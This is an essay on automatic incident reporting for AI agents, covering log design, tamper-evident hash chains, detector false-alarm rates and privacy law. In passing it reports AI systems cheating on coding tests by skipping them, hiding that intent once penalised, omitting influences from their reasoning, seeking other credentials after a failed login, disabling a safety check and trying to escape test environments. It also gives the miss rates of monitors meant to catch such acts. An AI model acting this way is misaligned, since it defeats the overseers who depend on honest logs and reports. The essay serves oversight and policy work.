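Sending all this to an authority after every incident would be slow, and much of it is confidential. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend sending a fairly short report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask for it.

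| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, records of changes and, after severe incidents, access to the model itself |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool allows and whether it needs a login | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

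The tool's state could include the contents of a shopping basket. If the basket already held thirty chairs when the agent started, an employee may have put them there. The agent's log might not show this, because it starts when the agent does. Some other evidence, such as browser settings, may exist only on the user's computer.

This split suits automatic reporting reasonably well, because software can send version numbers and tool names without anyone reading them first. Redacted extracts are harder to automate, because a program that misjudges what is sensitive could send a customer's password to the regulator.

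### An incident as a series of steps

Ezell and colleagues concentrate on causes. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They propose describing the incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to it. Each step might be a piece of reasoning, a tool call, or a change to the agent's memory. They designed the scheme for attacks but think their way of describing agents could also work when the agent itself caused the incident.

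Suppose the trajectory for the chairs looked like this:

1. In January, the company saves a login that works on both sites and lets the agent buy without approval.
2. In March, an employee asks the agent to practise ordering thirty chairs on the test site.
3. The test site fails to load.
4. The agent searches for the shop's name and opens the live site.
5. The live site accepts the saved login.
6. The agent places the order.

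A recorder that saved only the last few seconds, as a car's does, would capture the sixth step and miss everything that explains it.

Pustozerova and colleagues add several items to the earlier framework, including everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, the messages it exchanges with other agents, and the chain of people and agents who passed the task along. They also separate what an agent could do from what it did. For example, an agent may have access to ten tools but use only one. It may officially need approval for a purchase, while the employee in charge clicks "approve" without looking.

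The entries also have to make sense to a reader. A record that the agent clicked at a certain point on the screen is useless unless it also shows that the point was on the "place order" button. Nobody yet knows how much activity a log needs to cover before and after an incident. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in April and the agent acts on it in November, the first relevant step happened seven months before the incident.

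### Making the log hard to change

The company that keeps the log may be tempted to edit it after an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may also manipulate logs if someone has compromised them or programmed them to do so. The logging software should therefore run somewhere the agent can't reach, and outsiders need a way to detect changes.

A hash chain is a standard way to do this. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, while a change to even one character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

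h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

This example has three entries and starts from h(0) = 0000. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| i | Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after someone changes 30 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the live site | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Put 30 chairs in the basket | b052 | e6f3 |
| 3 | Placed the order | 41d9 | 9a28 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third code, even though the third entry is the same. Anyone who knows that the last code used to be 41d9 can tell that someone has altered the log.

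The company could still edit the entry and recalculate all the codes after it, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the last code. An agent's software could send the latest code to an authority every hour. The authority would learn almost nothing about the company's business from the codes, but it could use them to check the log if it later had a reason to ask for it.

A hash chain can't prove that an entry is true or that the software logged every event. If the software had never recorded the thirty chairs going into the basket, the first and third entries would still form a valid chain. A company could reduce this risk by sending all the agent's actions through the logging software and, as with automated lane keeping, stopping the agent whenever the recorder fails. Outside records, such as the supplier's record of the order, are a further check because the company can't edit them.

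### Clocks, versions and identities

To compare the two companies' records, an investigator has to match their timestamps. If the supplier's clock is five seconds slow, its server may appear to have confirmed the order before the agent placed it. A hash chain establishes the sequence of entries within one log but not between two. An order number recorded in both logs would help more than a precise clock.

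A report should identify the versions of the model, the system prompt, the agent's software and its tools. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced the problem to a change in the system prompt. A report that gave only the model's version would have left out the cause. With all four versions recorded, an authority could group the reports that share the same combination.

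Each running agent needs an identifier too, because a company may run hundreds of copies with different tools and memories. Chan and colleagues call each copy an agent instance. They propose linking each instance to a legally responsible person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner, though the link needn't be public.

The purchasing agent used the company's own login, so the supplier's records would look as if an employee had ordered the chairs. If the agent had used a separate identity, the supplier's clerk could have seen that software had placed the order and might have called sooner.

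### How long to keep logs, and in what format

Companies often delete logs to protect privacy and save storage. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

Keeping logs for only thirty days would have been too short for most of the 2026 incidents that developers found in their own records, and even six months would have been too short for Anthropic's fourth break-in. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent has access to accounts that can make purchases, even if nothing has gone wrong. A company could also delete the logged text early and keep the times, versions and actions, which take up less space and usually reveal less.

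The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties along with its other rules for high-risk systems. An agent that buys office furniture probably isn't high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool use, changes to memory or delegation. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Such a list is much easier to write for one narrow use than for agents in general.

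Technical standards only partly fill the gap. OpenTelemetry, an open-source telemetry project that many software companies use, has conventions for recording an agent's name, its model and its use of tools. They recommend leaving out the text of prompts and answers by default because it may be sensitive. That suits engineers who want to know why a program is slow, but it omits much of what an incident investigator needs. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a broader standard for logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting attacks on agents.

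### Can investigators trust the reasoning text?

The agent's reasoning text is the closest thing in the log to an explanation. For example, an agent might use a company's main site instead of its test site. If it wrote "the test site is down, so I will use the main one", the company should probably tell it to stop when a test fails. If it wrote "this is the test site", the company should make the two sites easier to tell apart.

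An agent's reasoning text sometimes shows what it intends to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that an OpenAI agent wrote plans in this text to cheat on coding tasks by skipping the tests. The cheating would have been harder to understand from the finished code alone.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested models by giving them example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested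 newer models by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Developers have replaced these models, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The experiments also used subtle influences on multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent that needs six steps to find and use a live website may have to write down more of its plan. Investigators should still treat the reasoning text as a hypothesis and test it, for example by rerunning the same version of the agent with the test site working. If the agent still went to the live site, the failed page would not fully explain its behavior.

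Regulators could also make the reasoning text less reliable by penalising companies for what it contains. Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised heavily for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without writing about it. Companies that faced penalties for suspicious text would have a reason to train their models not to produce it. It seems safer to keep the text for investigators and base the automatic report on the agent's actions. The deployer may not have the full text anyway, since some developers give customers only a summary.

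### A report on the thirty chairs

An automatic report on the purchasing agent could be short. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 10:03:05 UTC | Machine |
| Companies | Names of the deployer and developer | Machine, from its settings |
| Agent instance | PA-0417 | Machine |
| Versions | Model 5.1, agent software 2.8, system prompt 14 | Machine |
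| Tools | Browser, saved login | Machine |
| Approval needed to buy | None | Machine |
| Task | Practise ordering 30 office chairs on the test site | Machine, though a person may need to remove private details |
| Actions | Opened the live site, put 30 chairs in the basket, placed the order | Machine |
| Trigger | The site's address differed from the one in the instructions | Machine, if somebody had written the rule |
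| Order total | $5,400 | Machine |
| Log | Last code 41d9, full log kept until 4 September | Machine |
| Was the order a mistake? | Yes | Person |
| Harm | $600 to return the chairs | Person, probably days later |
| Others affected | The supplier | Person |
| Likely cause | The test site failed, and the login worked on both sites | Person, perhaps with help from software |

The agent could fill in the first eleven fields within a second of placing the order. A person would have to fill in the other four, including the harm. The agent could send its part immediately and leave the rest blank for the company to complete, much as carmakers update their crash reports.

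The authority would have to read the unfinished report cautiously. If the employee had seen the test site fail and told the agent to buy the chairs from the live site instead, the first eleven fields could look almost the same.

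## Can an agent's incidents be detected automatically?

An AI agent's mistakes are harder to detect than a car crash because they often involve the same actions as its successes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a user typed "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user did want to delete a job, but this one could have belonged to someone else.

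To judge an action, a detector therefore has to compare it with a rule, the user's instructions or what happened afterwards.

### Rules and error messages

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden addresses or a spending limit. The address list would have caught the order for thirty chairs, but a $10,000 spending limit would not have, because the chairs cost $5,400.

Software can apply rules quickly and consistently. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a rule checker on 50 harmless conversations in each of four case studies. The checker raised no false alarms and typically took about two millionths of a second per event. But the test assumed that the checker had correct information about the facts its rules depend on, such as whether a customer had consented.

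Rules also miss mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as ordering the wrong chairs from the right website. Breaking a rule isn't always a mistake either, since an employee may have told the agent to use the live site. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity for a few actions. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent's automatic checks should never approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to switch off the automatic mode or run the command personally.

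Error messages are another possible trigger. In the chairs example, the test site failed to load just before the agent went to the live one, and the same thing happened with the US visa forms. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in and began searching for other credentials, and another that failed a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. But agents run into errors constantly and usually handle them properly, so a better trigger might be an error followed by an action outside the task's limits.

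Many failures produce no error message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false successes", in which an agent wrongly reports that it has finished its task, so anyone reading only its last message would miss the failure.

### Models that read the log

A classifier here is a model that reads part of an agent's log and judges whether an action is acceptable. In Claude Code's automatic mode, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, a fast first stage, biased towards blocking, decides whether to block. If it decides to block, a slower second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, so they can compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

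Anthropic built this system to block actions, but a block could also trigger a report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company has since added for its security tests. It monitors for models trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Classifiers are more flexible than rules, but they can also miss kinds of misbehaviour that their designers didn't describe. *Hodoscope* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 rated one problematic action by a coding agent as non-suspicious. The paper describes a tool that plots agents' actions so that people can look for problems without listing them in advance. Weaker models got better at detecting misbehaviour when examples found with the tool were added to their instructions. This seems a sensible use of people's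 time, because each new type of failure they find can be added to an automatic check.

### Complaints, other agents and admissions

Users and third parties may notice a mistake that isn't in the log, but they may disagree about what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that there may be no single true account of an incident between people and an agent. A customer may think the agent disobeyed, while the developer thinks the instructions were vague.

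Other agents could file reports too. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes malicious instructions to another company's agent. The first agent's company can't see the effect, but the second agent may be able to report it. Such reports would be particularly useful when people run agents on their own computers, where no company is monitoring them.

An authority would also have to deal with false reports, which agents can write persuasively and in large numbers. An attacker could send thousands to distract the authority from a real incident. Chan and colleagues think their proposal to link an agent to a responsible person or company might discourage this. They haven't tested how accurate agents' reports would be.

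The agent could also report its own mistakes. Anthropic recommends that outside testers first ask a model, under close supervision, to try to escape its test environment, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. That works best when the agent can easily tell that it has succeeded. In a false success, the agent has already misreported its work, so asking it for an incident report may not help. If an agent admits a mistake, that is a good reason to check the log, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

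### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector sends mostly false alarms if incidents are rare enough. The figures below are illustrative because nobody knows how common reportable incidents are.

Suppose agents run 100 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 contains a reportable incident. A detector that catches 90% of these 1,000 incidents sends 900 true reports. If it also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other sessions, it sends about 100,000 false reports, so fewer than 1% of its reports are true.

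The general formula is:

share of reports that are real = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of sessions with a reportable incident, c is the share of incidents that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary sessions that cause a false alarm. Only f varies in the next table.

| Ordinary sessions that cause a false alarm | True reports a day | False reports a day | Share of reports that are real |
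|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 900 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.0009%, or 9 in a million | 900 | About 900 | 50% |

For half the reports to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about nine per million sessions. Catching more incidents would barely help. A detector that catches every incident but has a 0.1% false alarm rate would send 1,000 true reports instead of 900, along with the same 100,000 false ones.

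NHTSA estimates that most crash reports take 15 minutes each. At that rate, the 0.1% detector's reports would occupy more than 3,000 people every day. The share of reports that are real depends heavily on how common incidents are. If one session in 1,000 contained an incident, nearly half of the same detector's reports would be real.

Showing that a detector is accurate enough is also hard. If a test of n ordinary sessions produces no false alarms, the true false alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule checker raised no false alarms in 200 harmless conversations, which shows only that its false alarm rate is probably below 1.5%. Showing that the rate was below nine in a million would take about 330,000 conversations with no false alarms.

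When Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins, the first stage raised about 2.3 million flags for each of the four incidents the search found. That stage was deliberately broad, so a more selective detector would raise fewer flags per incident.

### How accurate are current detectors?

Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

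A false alarm rate of 0.4% is low enough for blocking, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually try another approach, but it is far too high for automatic reports to an authority. The rate is also per action. If an agent takes 50 actions in a session and each has an independent 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm, about 18% of ordinary sessions will cause at least one.

False alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector for information leaks to flag 5% of harmless actions. If the alarms were independent, about 69% of sessions would have had at least one flag, but only 59% did. A regulator should therefore ask for error rates per session, since it can't reliably calculate them from the rates per action.

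The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the actions from sessions where an employee refused permission or someone noticed the problem later, so the test excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent overwrites the code's shared history, the classifier has to decide whether the request covered that. A manager might struggle with the same question, so a better model won't necessarily solve the problem.

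Other tests produced very different results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on records of agents' interactions, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tried to detect false successes with a fairly simple statistical model.

| Detector and test | Size of test | Incidents caught | False alarms |
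|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier on employees' real sessions (Anthropic) | 52 unauthorised and 10,000 ordinary actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier on planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 commands | 89% | Not measured in this test |
| Claude Code's automatic mode on ambiguous tasks (BestHub) | 253 actions | 19% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity model in its more sensitive setting (*CT0*) | 125 risky and 111 safe records | 82% | 32% |
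| Statistical model for false successes (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | Benchmark tasks | 72% | About 5% |

The ambiguous tasks are a harsh test, because their designers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The classifier also checks only some types of action, which covered 160 of the 253. Even among those 160, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones. The difference from Anthropic's 17% suggests that the mix of cases matters at least as much as the quality of the classifier.

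The false-success detector did respectably in a test, but almost all its flags could be wrong in real use if false successes are much rarer there. When it flagged 10% of sessions in the test, half its flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of all the sessions were false successes. If only one session in 100,000 were a false success, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 7,500 would be correct.

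All these figures apply only to activity that a detector scans. Before the 2026 break-ins came to light, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its model evaluations, after the fact. If a company scans a tenth of its sessions with a detector that catches 90% of incidents, it will catch about 9% of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting that also left a gap, by disabling both blocking and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting independent evaluators work inside developers to check what the developers' monitors cover and what happens to the flags.

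### Would human review fix the false alarms?

Developers already receive far more alarms than their staff could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal use a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other software then filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts. If a person had to approve each automatic report, software would still make most of the decisions about what reached that person.

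People can also be poor reviewers. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic compared its classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 143 (14%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so employees protecting their own files might do better. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests in normal use, and they seem unlikely to read all of them carefully.

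A specialist who studies a flagged log has more time and a clearer job. Even so, Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing people who approve agents' decisions by planting known mistakes and counting how many they catch. An authority could require companies to test their incident reviewers the same way.

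### What Microsoft learned from billions of crashes

Windows Error Reporting is probably the closest precedent for automatic reports on this scale. Microsoft introduced it in 1999 to collect reports when programs crashed or stopped responding. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) describes how it grew to cover about a billion computers. Its roughly 60 servers could process more than 100 million reports a day.

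Microsoft could handle so many reports because it grouped them by label, so programmers didn't have to read each one. The computer gave each crash a label, usually made up of the program, the component that failed and the exact place in its code. Reports with the same label went into the same "bucket". Most contained little more than the label and only added one to the bucket's count. If programmers needed more information to find the fault, the system could request it from the next computers that crashed in the same way.

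Counting reports quickly showed which faults mattered most. During an internal trial of Office 2010, the 20 most common bugs in each program caused 30% to 50% of its reports. Counting also helped find causes that no single report revealed. In one case, 96% of the computers that had a particular crash were running one outside company's device driver, far more than its market share. The company then found the bug.

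*Debugging in the (Very) Large* estimates that the system may have put up to 37% of reports in the Office trial in the wrong bucket because it split single bugs across several buckets. Among Windows kernel crashes in 2008, up to 14% were in the wrong bucket because the system had combined different bugs. These errors were tolerable because the aim was to find common faults rather than to classify every report correctly. Raw counts could also mislead, since one computer sent 27,000 reports.

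An authority could use the same method for AI agents. It could group reports by the agent's version, the tool it used and the rule it broke, and examine a group closely only when it grew unusually fast. If a new version of an agent doubled the number of alarms overnight, that would be worth investigating even if most individual alarms were false.

The trigger for a crash report is harder to copy. An operating system can detect that a program has stopped working without any information about what the user wanted, and the place in the code where it stopped also helps identify the cause. But if a spreadsheet program adds up a column incorrectly and keeps running, Windows has no crash to report. An agent's mistakes are often more like this kind of error than like a crash.

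### Which incidents could trigger a report without a person?

Automatic reporting is most defensible when an agent crosses a preset limit that applies regardless of what the user wanted and that ordinary work rarely crosses. Software can then detect the event without inferring anyone's intentions.

| Event | Trigger | Could the report go without a person's review? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in a closed test connects to the internet | Network record | Yes |
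| An agent opens a system that is forbidden in all circumstances | Fixed rule | Yes |
| An agent gets past a firm limit on spending or deletions | Fixed rule | Yes, if nobody can approve exceptions |
| An agent appears to exceed a vague instruction | Classifier | No, a person should review it first |
| An agent wrongly says that it has finished a task | Classifier or complaint | No |
| An agent says that it has made a mistake | Admission | No, but it should prompt a review |
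| A customer or another agent reports harm | Complaint | No, somebody has to check it |

Even for the events marked "yes", the automatic report should record only that the agent crossed the limit, not that it harmed anyone or caused a control incident.

Companies could also send the authority daily counts of classifier alarms and keep the logs themselves. The counts would be too unreliable to prove that any one agent had failed, but the authority could use a sudden rise to decide where to look.

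## Who would see the data, and what happens to privacy?

Incident reports from AI agents raise harder privacy problems than crash reports do. A US agency that collects information must justify any questions about matters "commonly considered private", such as religion or sexual behaviour. NHTSA stated that its crash reports involve no sensitive questions, but an authority that collected agents' logs could not make the same claim.

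Suppose the purchasing agent can read the office email. One of the thirty chairs is for an employee with a back injury, so the agent opens a message she sent to the personnel department with her surgeon's letter attached. The letter is now in the activity log, along with the prices the company negotiated, the name of the supplier's clerk and possibly the password for the company's account. The employee has never used the agent and may not know it exists.

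Ezell and colleagues point out that existing AI incident databases, which are voluntary, usually leave out material such as an agent's reasoning text because it may be sensitive. A mandatory scheme could collect that material, but it would need rules about who may see it.

### Whose information is in the log?

| Interest | Example from the purchasing agent's log | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
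| Users' privacy | The office manager's instructions and browsing | The employer or the authority uses the log to judge the manager's work |
| Other people's privacy | The surgeon's letter, the clerk's name | Strangers read about an employee's health |
| Trade secrets | Negotiated prices, the developer's system prompt | A competitor gets them through a public records request |
| Security | The saved password | A thief uses it to order more chairs |

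These interests can conflict. The office manager may want the company to delete the log, while someone the agent has harmed may need it as evidence. Companies can also cite one interest to hide another. For example, a developer that doesn't want to reveal a badly written system prompt can say it is protecting its customers' privacy.

The security risk grows when an authority collects many companies' records in one place. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned companies that they might have had access to these records. A database of agents' incidents would be a similar target because, even without personal data, it would list faults that developers hadn't fixed yet.

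### Los Angeles and the scooters

The US case closest to automatic reporting involves rented electric scooters. In 2018 Los Angeles began requiring permits for companies such as Bird, Lime and Lyft. To get one, a company had to send the city the start and end of every ride in real time, and the route within 24 hours. The data did not include riders' names.

Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters to work and to visit friends, sued the city. He argued that collecting the data was itself an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits government searches. In his complaint, he alleged that the data located a scooter to within about a centimetre, and he cited research in which programmers could identify half the people in a data set from only two random time-and-location points. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning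 Experts* (2021) supported him, arguing that the city could easily link rides to individual riders.

The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the city in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a business generally can't expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, reasoning that people can hardly live without a phone and that phones reveal their location without their doing anything.

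Hurwitz thought scooters were different for several reasons. A rider chooses to rent one and understands that the company tracks the ride to charge for it. The next rider is usually someone else, so the city doesn't get a continuous record of one person's movements. People can also get around without a scooter. The city might later be able to identify riders by using other data, but the court did not think this made the collection a search.

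The ruling gives fairly good support to a law that requires agents to report a time, a software version and the rule they broke, but much weaker support to one that requires whole logs. Logs are full of names, unlike scooter data, which doesn't name anyone. The employee with the back injury never chose to give her surgeon's letter to an AI company. And if people come to use agents all day for work, agents may start to resemble phones more than scooters. Another appeals court had already ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people can reasonably expect their emails to stay private even though an email provider stores them, and an agent's log may contain those same emails.

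The appeals court in the scooter case didn't decide whether the programme would be lawful if it were a search, though the trial judge had thought it would be. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that police may still need a warrant to obtain a particular customer's location history. A California law also restricts the state's access to electronic data, but the court ruled that it gave Sanchez no right to bring this kind of lawsuit. The state's attorney general could have brought one.

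### Companies' records and cars' recorders

Companies have constitutional rights over their own records, separate from any rights their customers have. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could go to jail without first being able to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car junkyard.

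An agent that reports within seconds leaves its company no time to object to each report, but that doesn't necessarily make automatic reporting unconstitutional. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that required banks to report large cash transactions, partly because the required information was limited and clearly described. But in 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over details of their hosts every month. The judge objected to how much data the city wanted, most of it about people who weren't suspected of anything. A law on agents would probably be safer in court if it listed a few fields and specific triggers, and let companies challenge the list before it took effect.

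Congress dealt more directly with the data in cars' crash recorders. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the person leasing it. Anyone else needs consent from that person, or authorisation from a court or similar authority, to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Investigators and researchers may not reveal the owner's personal information.

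The Act covers only the data in the recorder, not the copy a car sends to its manufacturer. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about their driving without proper consent. Some of the data reached insurers. The resulting settlement bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. A law that made an agent's log the customer's property would have the same gap if it didn't cover the copy on the developer's servers.

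### Europe's small crash message

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes, and only what those purposes require. An authority that investigates agents' mistakes could justify collecting the address of the website where the agent placed its order, but would struggle to justify collecting the surgeon's letter. It generally couldn't pass the report to the tax office without a separate legal basis.

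Public authorities have to follow these rules too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which Latvia's tax authority had asked an online marketplace for regular data on cars for sale, including the sellers' phone numbers, with no end date. The court held that the authority could do this only if it showed that it needed the data for a specific purpose and stopped when it no longer did. The ruling suggests that the EU could require continuous reports from agents if it kept them narrow.

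eCall, the emergency call system required in new car models since 2018, is a good example of narrow reporting. Its message can't exceed 140 bytes, or about two lines of plain text. The law forbids constant tracking, so the unit in the car normally keeps only the car's last three positions. It connects to the phone network only after a crash or when someone presses the emergency button. The message includes the car's identification number, so it isn't anonymous, and privacy depends mostly on how little data is sent.

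Such a small message is enough because its main purpose is to send an ambulance to the right place, and the crew can find out the rest on arrival. A regulator that got an equally small message from an agent could learn that something had gone wrong, but would need more data to find out why.

### The ChatGPT logs and the *New York Times*

A log that a company keeps for a regulator is also available to courts. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs of chats that users had deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order covered the chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

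According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's free version and most paid subscriptions but not its plans for large companies and universities. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. That October, OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could see it.

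The newspaper also wanted to read chats. It originally asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI said that 99.99% of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case and later proposed to search for the relevant chats and hand over only those. But Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had relied on OpenAI removing identifying details and on a court order restricting what the newspaper's side could do with the chats.

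OpenAI complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and news articles.

If a safety law made companies keep agents' logs for two years, lawyers in divorce, patent and employment cases could ask for them too. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by restricting other uses of the logs, but the restriction would have to be in the law from the start.

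### Contracts that leave no log

The order did not affect businesses that had signed zero data retention contracts with OpenAI, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Under these contracts, the developer doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Such contracts are popular with banks, hospitals and law firms, which have their own duties of confidentiality. But a developer that keeps nothing can't search its records for past incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

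In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether their most capable models made zero-retention contracts too risky. Anthropic required customers to let it keep data from those models for at least 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. An OpenAI executive gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, where each question may look harmless by itself.

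OpenAI's answer was a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the prompts and answers stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt. Software looks for patterns across conversations. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity.

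Anthropic then took a similar step on 1 September, when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that business customers would be able to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system reached public beta in November. In the meantime, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers some customers temporary zero retention for their internal business applications.

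The weakness of this approach for incident reporting is that a developer might learn only that an agent had made a low-severity unauthorised purchase. To find out what happened, the developer or the authority would have to ask the customer, who may be partly to blame and may prefer not to share the log.

Zero retention already has one exception for reports that the law requires. US developers must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag and has people review them, even for zero-retention customers. A law on agents could create a second exception for serious incidents, but it would need to define "serious incident" carefully, because the term is much vaguer than "child sexual abuse material".

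### Can software remove the private parts?

The simplest remedy is redaction, or deleting names, addresses and passwords before anyone else sees the log. But a text can identify someone without naming them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and her relatives. An agent's log will often contain similar clues. Careful redaction can also be slow. OpenAI estimated that anonymising the 20 million chats would take about 12 weeks.

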